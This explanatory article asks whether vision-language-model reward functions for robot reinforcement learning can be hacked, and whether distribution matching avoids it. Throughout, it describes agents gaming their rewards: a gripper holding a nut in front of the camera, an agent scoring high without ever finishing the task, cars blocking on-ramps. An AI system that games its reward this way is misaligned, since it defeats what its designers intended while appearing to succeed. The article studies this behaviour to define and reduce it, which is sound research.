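# Can Vision-Language Reward Models Be Hacked, and Does Distribution Matching Avoid It?

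## The claim and the ideas behind it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores its behaviour, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that scores higher. A person can ask for a nut on a peg in a few words, but turning that request into a reward function over joint angles and object positions takes expertise, and the function often rewards something slightly different from what the person meant. One alternative is to use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text. The VLM receives pictures of the agent's behaviour and the written instruction, and its estimate of how well they match becomes the reward. The main worry is reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without getting better at the task.

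*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, proposes an alternative to VLM rewards for turning language into behaviour. According to the project page, the method generates a video from the instruction, replaces each frame with the most similar real observation from the agent's past, and has a pretrained agent imitate the result. Sikchi and colleagues write in the introduction that VLM rewards "can be hacked", whereas their method's imitation step "admits a unique solution". In the conclusion they go further and list reward hacking among the things the framework bypasses.

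Versions of the idea still appear. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) ends by suggesting that learning from expert video alone reduces "risks like reward hacking", although its training signal is itself a score, built from rank correlations. So we should ask what about imitation is supposed to protect against reward hacking, and a few concepts from reinforcement learning are enough for that.

### A robot, a nut and a peg

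Suppose an agent controls a robot arm that has to put a nut on a peg. The state of the world at any moment includes the angles of the joints, the position of the nut, and whether the gripper is closed. The agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every state, it assigns a probability to each available action.

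Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the observation the agent receives, such as a camera image. Many different states can produce the same image, which is called perceptual aliasing. For example, a picture of a door could come from any number of places in a building. The distinction matters here because a designer who wants the nut on the peg cares about the state, while a VLM that scores images receives only the observation.

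Three outcomes can stand in for the whole range of states:

| Outcome | True reward | VLM reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: the nut is on the peg | 1 | 0.8 |
| B: the gripper holds the nut in front of the peg, so that from the camera's position it looks placed | 0 | 0.9 |
| C: the nut is on the table | 0 | 0.1 |

The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the VLM reward is the proxy used in training. The numbers in the example are invented, but both parts of it have happened. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot on a task called Assemble-Nut using only a VLM's labels of success or failure. The VLM often labeled the task a success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking the nut up, and over five training runs the agent collected high VLM reward without ever completing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from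 human preferences* (2017) describes the camera trick in an experiment with human judges. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

### Return as a weighted sum

An agent collects rewards over many steps, so training needs a way to add them up. The usual sum is the return,

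G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. Since the policy and the world may both involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average of G over everything that could happen.

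There is a second way to compute the same quantity, and the comparison between VLM rewards and imitation depends on it. Instead of following the agent through time and adding up rewards, one can ask how much of its time the agent spends in each state. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The expected reward at step t is then the sum, over all states s, of the probability of being in s at that step times r(s). Adding up the steps with their discounts and collecting the terms that belong to the same state gives

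(1 − γ) × expected return = Σₛ d(s) r(s), with d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

The function d is the policy's visitation distribution, the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. Much of the literature calls it the occupancy measure and often defines it over pairs of state and action, but the algebra is the same. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) includes that factor in its definition of the return, while *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out. The choice does not affect which policy is best, because the factor multiplies every return by the same positive number.

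We can picture the discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. Then d(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s when the episode ends.

For the robot, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the nut lies on the table for the first three steps and sits on the peg from then on. The share of C is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271, and the share of A is the remaining 0.729. With the true rewards as r, the weighted sum is 0.729 × 1 + 0.271 × 0 = 0.729. With the VLM rewards, it is 0.729 × 0.8 + 0.271 × 0.1, or about 0.61. The two sums differ only in the rewards, because the behaviour, and therefore the weights, are the same.

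From here on it is simpler to forget the time the arm needs for carrying the nut, and to let the agent divide its time among A, B and C in any proportions it likes. Write a, b and c for the three shares. The true return is then just a, and the VLM return is 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.1c. (Both are on the scale where the weights add up to 1.)

All possible divisions of time form a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. Real environments have more corners, and many mixtures are impossible because a robot cannot be in a state without first getting there. Karwowski and colleagues state that, for finite problems, the achievable visitation distributions still form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from policies that never randomise. Expected return is a linear function on that solid, so some corner always attains the maximum.

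### Maximising a score and matching a target

Training on the VLM reward maximises 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.1c, which is highest at b = 1. The agent then always holds the nut in front of the peg, earning a VLM return of 0.9 and a true return of 0. Putting the nut on the peg would earn 0.8 and 1. Each tenth of its time that the agent moves from A to B raises the VLM return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.1. The VLM reward is fairly good by ordinary standards, since it scores A far above C. But maximisation leads the agent to whichever outcome scores highest, so scoring one bad outcome above A is enough to make the agent fail the task.

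Distribution matching instead takes a target distribution, usually the visitation distribution of someone who demonstrates the task, and looks for the policy whose own distribution is closest to it. A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and this example uses squared distance for simplicity. If the demonstrator always has the nut on the peg, the target is (1, 0, 0). The distance from this target, which doesn't depend on how the VLM scores B, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an agent that splits its time evenly between A and B, 2 for one that stays at B, and 0 for one that stays at A.

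RLZero's claim rests on a good intuition. An agent that maximizes a score always has a reason to seek a higher one. But if it instead minimizes a distance, it has nothing more to gain from strange behavior once it reaches the minimum.

The two kinds of objective differ in form. Reward maximisation is linear in the visitation distribution, while Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, place imitation among the goals that a nonlinear function on the same space can express. Zahavy and colleagues prove that some of these goals are not equivalent to maximising any fixed reward. In the nut example, suppose the demonstrator has the nut on the peg 70 percent of the time and on the table 30 percent, so the target is (0.7, 0, 0.3). A fixed reward can make that mixture optimal only if it is equal for A and C, since otherwise the agent would do better by dropping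 the worse of the two. But then every other mixture of A and C is also optimal, so the reward doesn't single out the target, whereas squared distance to the target is minimised only at the target itself.

Distribution matching also selects a policy with a true return of 0.7 when 1 was available, because it reproduces the demonstrator's time at the table as faithfully as the demonstrator's successes. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) make a related point about language models in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A question may have an enormous number of correct answers, any of which would do, and they argue that the aim in such cases is usually to maximise reward, with no need to match the demonstrator's distribution. For a question with k correct answers, they count 2ᵏ − 1 policies that spread their choices evenly over some selection of those answers. With ten correct answers,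 there are 1,023 such policies, all of them optimal, and a matching objective singles out whichever distribution the demonstrator happened to have. A unique solution therefore sometimes comes from fixing details that the designer never cared about. This is a drawback, though it may be worth accepting if matching keeps the agent away from B.

### One claim, three questions

Knowing that an objective "admits a unique solution" does not by itself tell us whether it "can be hacked", because hacking concerns what an agent ends up doing. Connecting the two takes several steps, and the nut example is enough to show that they are different properties.

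Reward maximisation can have more than one solution. If the VLM gave A and B 0.9 each, every mixture of the two would be optimal, with a true return anywhere between 0 and 1. Ties like this did not cause the failure with the nut, because the VLM reward in the table has exactly one best mixture, all B, and the agent that finds it has hacked the reward. Even when the best distribution is unique, the policy may not be. Karwowski and colleagues note that the visitation distribution over states and actions determines the policy only in states that the policy visits. In other states the policy can be anything, so many policies can share the same distribution.

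The solution is the intended behaviour if the target is (1, 0, 0). In RLZero, the target comes from a generated video and a search for similar-looking images, with no demonstrator in the robot's own world. If that search returned pictures of B for a video of A, the target would be (0, 1, 0). The matching objective would still have one solution, at distance zero, but with the nut in mid-air. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question that uniqueness does not settle.

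The algorithm may not reach the solution shown in the triangle. An actual agent adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and Milosevic and Scherf point out that the map from those parameters to the visitation distribution is highly non-convex, so training looks for a local optimum whatever the shape of the objective. Matching also still involves rewards during training. The general method of Zahavy and colleagues solves such problems by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a sequence of changing rewards, and an agent may exploit flaws in those as well. Incomplete optimisation can also help the designer. If a robot trained on the VLM reward finds A first and never tries holding the nut in front of the camera, it will keep putting nuts on pegs at a score of 0.8.

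## How a vision-language model becomes a reward

A VLM can produce a reward in several quite different ways, though Sikchi and colleagues write about VLM rewards as if they were all one method. The methods differ in how much of the agent's behaviour the model receives and how often the training code queries it, and both affect what an agent could exploit. Gumbsch and colleagues sort them into four groups, which are comparing embeddings, prompting for a score, learning from preferences, and generating reward code. Reward code mostly reads simulator variables instead of images, so it raises different problems. The table subdivides the other three groups and adds scorers used for generated images.

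| Kind of reward | What the model receives | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | One image and a sentence | A cosine between −1 and 1 |
| Video similarity | A video of the episode, and a sentence or a demonstration video | One number per episode |
| Success question | A few frames and a yes-or-no question | 1 or 0 |
| Progress score | Single frames or a video, and the task | A percentage or a grade |
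| Preference | Two images or short clips, and the task | The better of the two, from which a second model usually learns a score |
| Human-preference scorer | A generated image and its prompt | A score that predicts which images people prefer |

The approach began with the similarity methods. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent robotics systems that query large VLMs about success or progress. *RoboStep* (2026) added another progress reward in November.

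### A picture and a sentence

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the two lists have the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, over a billion combinations, then adjusted both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others. CLIP therefore learned which text belongs to which picture, but it was not trained to measure how close a picture comes to fulfilling an instruction.

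Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless used the similarity directly as a reward, and trained a simulated humanoid to kneel and do the splits with it. If t is the embedding of the instruction and x is the embedding of an image of state s, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R(s) = (t · x) / (‖t‖ ‖x‖)

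The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Suppose the instruction "a nut on a peg" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), with length 5. A picture of the nut beside the peg has the embedding (4, 3, 0), also with length 5, so its reward is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. In a second picture the nut is on the peg, but a shadow has fallen across the table, and the embedding is (12, 16, 15), with length 25. Its reward is (36 + 64) / 125 = 0.8. The unfinished task scores higher, because the shadow turns the second vector away from the instruction. (Real embeddings are far longer, and no single entry stands for anything as tidy as a shadow.)

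During training, the program stores the agent's steps in a buffer and renders one image per step. It embeds the instruction once, passes the images through CLIP in batches, and writes each image's cosine similarity to the instruction into the buffer as the reward for that step. Each humanoid run lasted 10 million steps, so CLIP scored about 10 million images per run.

A single image shows depth only indirectly, and it doesn't show a contact point that the gripper covers. It also doesn't show velocity, so a robot holding a kneeling pose can look exactly like one passing through that pose on its way to the floor. The return helps a little to tell these apart, because an agent that holds the pose collects the reward at many steps. But adding up scores for separate images can't recover the order of events. Zhang and colleagues point out that similar-looking states can mean different things depending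 on what happened before.

### Goal-baseline regularisation

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a remedy for things like the shadow. It needs a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the task. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Scale all embeddings to length 1, and let g be the goal sentence, b the baseline sentence and s the image. If L is the line through b and g, the regularised reward is

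R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.

With α = 0, the formula reduces to 1 − ½‖s − g‖². Since both vectors have length 1, this equals s · g, the plain cosine. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts. For values in between, the squared distance from the image to the goal has a part along the line and a part at right angles to it, and the regularisation multiplies the second part by (1 − α)². A larger α therefore makes the reward less sensitive to anything that doesn't separate the two sentences.

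In the nut example, g is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the baseline "a nut and a peg" be (1, 0, 0). The rewards are then:

| Picture | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut beside the peg | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Nut on the peg, in shadow | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.996 |

The order flips, as desired, at an α of about 0.59. But the projection discards anything the two sentences don't distinguish, including things that matter, such as whether the gripper has let go of the nut. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may not capture everything relevant, so they tune α. They found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, the reward resembled the slope of the hill once they had both given the scene realistic textures and applied the regularisation.

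Regularisation does not help when a gripper holds the nut in front of the peg, because it can only remove information from an embedding, and the camera never recorded the depth.

### Whole videos

Some tasks are hard to recognise from a single image. For example, a half-open drawer may be opening or closing. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang et al., 2023) therefore gives zero reward until the last step of the episode, then scores the video. It embeds 32 of the video's 128 frames with S3D, a network trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities. The reward is the dot product z_d · z_v, where z_v is the embedding of the episode and z_d is the embedding of either a sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer", or a demonstration video.

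This product omits the cosine's division by vector length. Gumbsch and colleagues found that its values varied by up to three orders of magnitude between successful videos of the same task, and they had to rescale them before training.

The video frames show motion and order, though still from one camera. Unlike an image score, a video score depends on the whole episode, but the weighted sum over visitation shares requires a reward that depends only on the current state. Two policies could therefore spend the same share of time in every state and still earn different video rewards.

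The agent may also have more information than its scorer. In RoboCLIP's experiments, the policy acted on the simulator's true state while the reward came from pixels, so the policy had exact object positions that the scorer could only estimate from images.

### Asking whether the task succeeded

A VLM that generates text can provide a reward by answering a question about whether the agent succeeded. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, fine-tuned DeepMind's Flamingo on clips people had labelled as successes or failures. Each clip had eight frames, one per second, and came with a question such as whether the agent had put a cactus to the left of a sofa. They counted a robot episode as a success only if the first clip was a failure and the last was a success, which excluded tasks that were already complete at the start. They tested the detector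 on recordings but, as Rocamonde and colleagues note, did not train policies with it.

Gumbsch and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning. It receives the instruction and five evenly spaced frames, and must output a single character, 1 or 0. In most experiments, they queried it once, at the end of the episode. One exception was the Assemble-Nut run that never completed the task, where they queried it at every step, which they consider impractical for real robots. Their longest simulated episodes had 300 steps, so five frames leave out 295 steps, and the robot could drop a nut and pick it up again between two frames.

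A reward of only 1 or 0 also gives an agent no sign that it is getting closer to completing the task. TOPReward, another 2026 method, instead uses the probability that a frozen VLM assigns to the token "true" when prompted about whether the task is complete. Zhang and colleagues warn that frozen models' scores often need normalising or thresholds before they work as rewards.

### Asking how far the task has come

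In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced GVL, which asks a VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each of 30 video frames. When they gave the frames in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the robot was doing. They suspect that the order itself served as a cue. GVL therefore shuffles the frames but still tells the VLM which one came first, because many videos would be just as plausible backwards. The VLM then has to rely on what each frame contains, but it loses the order of events. GVL was originally a tool for tasks like filtering datasets and learning from existing recordings. Gumbsch and colleagues later used the final frame's percentage as a reward.

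A newer approach is to fine-tune the VLM for grading. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that grade the full video of an episode from 1 to 5. A 1 means no visible progress, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Existing robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team created failure examples by cutting videos short or by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil.

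They chose grades after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict success, a continuous progress value, or one of five progress levels, then trained policies on its predictions. Both progress rewards did nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, and the learned success reward did clearly worse. They settled on five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous value.

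One grade per episode gives little information about which of several hundred actions were good. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead give feedback during the episode, using three separately trained versions of Qwen3-VL. One judges whether the task is complete, one places the current frame on an eleven-step scale from 0 to 1, and one compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns +1 or −1 depending on which is closer to the goal. Each receives one to three frames. Because the VLM is slow, they query it only every K steps and repeat the last reward in between, so the agent may be rewarded for a scene that has since changed.

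The training labels were based on elapsed time, so a frame 70 percent of the way through a demonstration was labeled as 0.7 progress. These labels are wrong whenever the demonstrator pauses or has to start again. The +1/−1 version ignores how far the agent moves at each step, so in theory an agent could take three small steps forward and one big step back, ending where it started with a total reward of +2.

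### Asking which picture is better

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows the VLM two images from the agent's experience and asks which one better achieves the goal. The VLM first describes and compares the images in words. A second prompt then has it use that text to label the first image, the second, or neither as better. The method discards pairs with no preference.

The labels train a small image network r, and the agent maximises the output of this network. The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that image 1 beats image 0 to

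P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

If the network gives two images scores of 1 and 0, it predicts a 73 percent chance that the VLM will choose the first. Training adjusts the scores to make the VLM's labels more probable. If the VLM keeps choosing images with the nut in front of the peg, the network learns to score those images higher.

For the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues collected 40 labels every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 in total. The small network supplied the reward everywhere else, so the agent could exploit the network's mistakes as well as the VLM's. In return, the method produces a graded reward even though the VLM is bad at assigning scores directly. When they asked it for a score between 0 and 1 on a drawer-opening task, most answers were probably 0, and the reward learned from them stayed at zero throughout. Comparisons worked better, but the VLM was more reliable when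 the images differed a lot in progress, which helps little in telling a finished task from a nearly finished one.

They also made the robot arm transparent in these images so that the VLM would focus on the object. As a result, the images did not show the scorer the gripper or what it was touching. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling (2025)* compares short segments of behaviour, using the first, middle and last frame of each, because a single frame shows too little of what the agent did.

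### Scorers for generated images

In image generation, the generator serves as the policy, and a scorer rates each finished picture against its prompt. Earlier scorers were built on CLIP or the similar model BLIP. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger Qwen2-VL and trains it on 1.17 million comparisons between two images for the same prompt. Panels of nine to nineteen people chose the image they preferred in each pair, except for some pairs where the choice came from a user of the image service Midjourney.

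The training resembles the Bradley-Terry step, but HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of one fixed score. It computes the probability that one image is preferred over the other by averaging over the possible scores of both images. A wide spread moves this probability towards one half, which reduces the effect of pairs that the annotators may have judged wrongly.

A camera image of a robot can hide contact and does not show velocity, but a generated image is itself the product, so no such information is missing. The scorer's judgement can still be wrong. The annotators weighed beauty, coherence and fit with the prompt together, and the scorer compresses all three into one number. A picture that lacks something the prompt asked for could therefore recover the lost score by being prettier.

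## What counts as reward hacking

A picture that makes up for a missing object by being prettier and a gripper that holds a nut in front of the camera both look like reward hacking, but the term is easy to apply too broadly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, lists four mechanisms under it, from exploiting a learned reward to manipulating the environment that runs a test, and warns against pooling them into one rate. To judge whether VLM rewards can be hacked, we need a definition that gives a clear answer for a particular reward.

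### One reversed pair

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for expected return. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. In the nut example, let π be "always A" (the nut is on the peg) and π′ be "always B" (the gripper holds it in front of the peg). Moving from π to π′ raises the VLM return from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0. This one reversed pair is enough to make the rewards hackable, even though the VLM reward ranks both A and B above C, where the nut lies on the table.

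Skalse and colleagues deliberately left how the agent learns out of their definition because deep reinforcement learning is hard to predict. It often stops short of the best policy, and it sometimes jumps to completely different behaviour late in training. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever path the training took. The resulting standard is very strict. Because the definition is symmetric, it also counts cases where excellent behaviour earns a low proxy score, even though an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the definition too strict.

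### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Their main theorem is that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. Two rewards are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order, as a reward and its double do. A reward counts as constant if it gives every policy the same return, even if the reward itself varies from state to state.

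We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its VLM return on the vertical axis. "Always A" is at (1, 0.8), "always B" at (0, 0.9) and "always C" at (0, 0.1). Both returns are weighted sums over the visitation distribution, so an agent that splits its time evenly between A and C is halfway between their points, at (0.5, 0.45). Mixtures of all three fill the triangle. A hack raises the VLM return and lowers the true return, which moves the point up and to the left. From any point inside the triangle, a small enough move in that direction stays inside it.

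Such moves are impossible only if the triangle flattens into a line. If the line slopes upwards, the two rewards are equivalent. If it is horizontal or vertical, one of them is constant. If it slopes downwards, the rewards rank everything in opposite order, which makes the pair as hackable as possible. Larger problems give a polygon with more corners, but the same argument applies. It depends on linearity, because otherwise a mixture could land off the straight line between its components and the points might not fill the shape.

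Suppose someone improves the VLM so that B scores 0.2 instead of 0.9. A now scores highest, as it should, but the rewards are still hackable. An agent that spends half its time at A and half at C has a VLM return of 0.45 and a true return of 0.5. One that spends 45 percent of its time at A and 55 percent at B has a VLM return of 0.47 and a true return of 0.45. B still scores higher than C, although the designer doesn't care which of them happens, so replacing C with B can raise the VLM return even if the agent spends slightly less time at A. The rewards become unhackable only if B scores exactly 0.1, the same as C. The VLM return is then 0.1 + 0.7a, where a is the share of time at A, so it ranks all policies correctly. A VLM is very unlikely to give exactly equal scores to every two images between which the designer is indifferent.

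Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy return, or only policies that hardly randomise. Their general condition is that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes a policy whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The loss among near-optimal policies may still be small. When B is 0.2, any policy whose VLM return is within 0.06 of the maximum has a true return of at least 0.9.

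The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and rewards that depend on the current state and action, whereas some VLM rewards score a whole video. The triangle argument also works for video scores if the agent can toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies and follow the chosen one throughout, because its expected score is then the average of the two policies' expected scores, however the VLM computes them. Skalse and colleagues use the same kind of mixing for policies that may change over time.

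### Choosing from a short list

The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as "always A", "always B" and "always C" with no mixtures. Only the three corners of the triangle then remain. With B at 0.2, no corner lies above and to the left of another, so the rewards are unhackable, even though they are not equivalent (the VLM reward ranks B above C, while the true reward has them tied). With B at 0.9, the rewards are still hackable, because corner B lies above and to the left of corner A.

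Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list containing at least two policies with different visitation distributions, and any true reward, some proxy of this harmless kind exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem by adding the condition that the visitation distributions must not all lie on one line. If the list contains only "always A" and "always C", for example, a proxy can rank the two correctly, incorrectly or as tied. These make it equivalent, hackable or constant, respectively, so no proxy of the harmless kind exists.

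The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but that is no reason to think a VLM's reward is one. Also, in most experiments on VLM rewards, the agent isn't choosing from a short list of policies, because a neural network's action probabilities change continuously during training.

### Value inversions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also places reward hacking in a broader category. The paper is mainly about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, which may mispredict the consequences of actions. It defines a value inversion as a case where policy π has a higher value than policy π′ under one valuation and a lower value under another. If the two valuations use different rewards, the inversion is reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. If they use the same reward but different predictions of what will happen, the paper calls it model exploitation.

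The triangle argument fails for wrong predictions because return is not linear in the probabilities of moving between states. The paper's proof uses gradients instead. At any policy, the gradient of a return is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise that return fastest. If the gradients of two returns point in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction at every policy, the two returns rank all policies the same way. So on any set of policies where each policy can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set, two valuations that are neither constant nor equivalent have an inversion. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case of this result.

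The paper also introduces a graded version, which counts an inversion only if the gap is larger than some amount ε under both valuations. It defines this for learned models, but the idea also applies to rewards. With the original VLM reward, an agent that spends 47 percent of its time at A and the rest at C has a VLM return of 0.43 and a true return of 0.47, while "always B" has a VLM return of 0.9 and a true return of 0. "Always B" is therefore better by 0.47 under the VLM reward and worse by 0.47 under the true reward, and no other pair is inverted by a larger gap under both. When the improved VLM scores B at 0.2, the largest such gap is about 0.06. Both versions of the VLM reward are hackable by the strict definition, but the improvement shrank the largest gap by a factor of eight.

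### Measuring against a reference policy

The strict definition also counts the negative of the true reward as a hackable proxy, though nobody would choose it as one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

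Suppose a reference policy spends 50 percent of its time at A, 10 percent at B and 40 percent at C. Under this policy, the original VLM reward has a correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, so it qualifies as a proxy. The optimised policy, "always B", has a true return of 0, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy, so this is reward hacking. The correlation only covers places the reference policy visits, so if that policy never visited B, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the agent would still end up at B.

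The table applies these tests to four possible proxies. The first two answer columns use the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

| Scores for A, B and C | Hackable over all mixtures? | Hackable over the three pure policies? | Hackable relative to the reference policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | No | No | No |
| −1, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Not a proxy, since the correlation is −1 |

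*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as the less strict of the two. The proxy in the second row shows the difference, because it has reversed pairs but an agent that maximises it does the task.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The environment closest to a VLM reward was a small grid world with a robot that waters tomatoes. The proxy gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. Optimising it cut the true reward from 5.86 under the reference policy to 2.35. In all five environments the proxy correlated with the true reward under the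 reference policy, and optimising it pushed the true reward below the reference level. Three of the environments came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the experiment shows that the definition fits familiar cases. It can't tell us how common they are. (Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a remedy, which penalises the agent for straying from the reference policy.)

What counts as reward hacking depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that an agent can fall below a very good reference policy and still be useful, and that a single baseline doesn't distinguish a policy just below it from one far below. They propose comparing the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. In the nut example, the nut would stay on the table, for a true return of 0. The robot that poses for the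 camera also has a true return of 0, so it is useless but does no harm.

A poor reference policy causes the opposite problem. In Gumbsch and colleagues' Assemble-Nut runs, the robot never completed the task. If the reference policy never completes it either, the robot's true return cannot fall below the reference policy's, so the runs don't count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. For experiments, it is more practical to define reward hacking as a higher score without any improvement at the task.

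### Noise, missed successes and missing instructions

An agent can exploit only some errors in a reward. Suppose the VLM's score for A is randomly 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The definitions use expected return, so "always A" is still worth 0.8 and no ranking changes. Noise like this slows learning. But an error that recurs whenever the same picture appears doesn't average out, and the agent can learn to produce that picture.

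False negatives, which are low rewards for behaviour that fulfils the instruction, can also leave the ranking correct. If a VLM that answers yes or no misses half of all completed tasks at random and never accepts a failure, A is worth 0.5 on average and B and C are worth 0, which is the correct order. But the agent is rewarded less often and may never learn the task. An agent can also fail to learn when a reward is highest in the right place but gives poor guidance elsewhere. In the plain version of MountainCar, without realistic textures, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the CLIP reward had roughly the right maximum, but they could not train an agent with it. This looks like stalled learning rather than hacking. False negatives are more dangerous when they are systematic. If the VLM scored A at 0.05, below the 0.1 for C, training would push the agent away from completing the task.

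An instruction may also omit part of what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy therefore ranks the two options in the wrong order even if the scorer judges the attic perfectly and gives no false positives. If the proxy rewarded the bedroom too, it would be unhackable (as long as each policy is a choice of which rooms to clean), because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

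Rocamonde and colleagues make the same distinction for VLM rewards. The reward can be wrong because the text contains too little information about what the person wants, or because the VLM generalises poorly from the text. A better VLM should help with poor generalisation. For complex tasks that are hard to put into one prompt, they suggest a dialogue between the VLM and the user.

A humanoid that should cross its arms is harder to classify. The agent that Rocamonde and colleagues trained on this instruction never succeeded, and they conjecture that CLIP can't distinguish the pose from ordinary standing. Suppose that such a humanoid merely stands there and still scores well. Has it hacked the reward? That depends on the score CLIP would give to crossed arms:

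- If standing scores higher, training actively discourages the humanoid from crossing its arms, and we have a reversed pair.
- If the two poses tie, the humanoid has no reason to cross its arms and will probably settle for whichever pose is easier.
- If crossed arms score higher, the reward ranks the two poses correctly and the agent has failed to find the better one.

In all three cases the proxy reward may have risen while the true reward stayed at zero, so all three count as hacking under the practical definition. But more training could solve the problem in the last case, while it would only entrench the problem in the first. A success rate of zero isn't enough to tell which case applies. That would require comparing CLIP's scores for pictures of both poses.

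### From hackable to hacked

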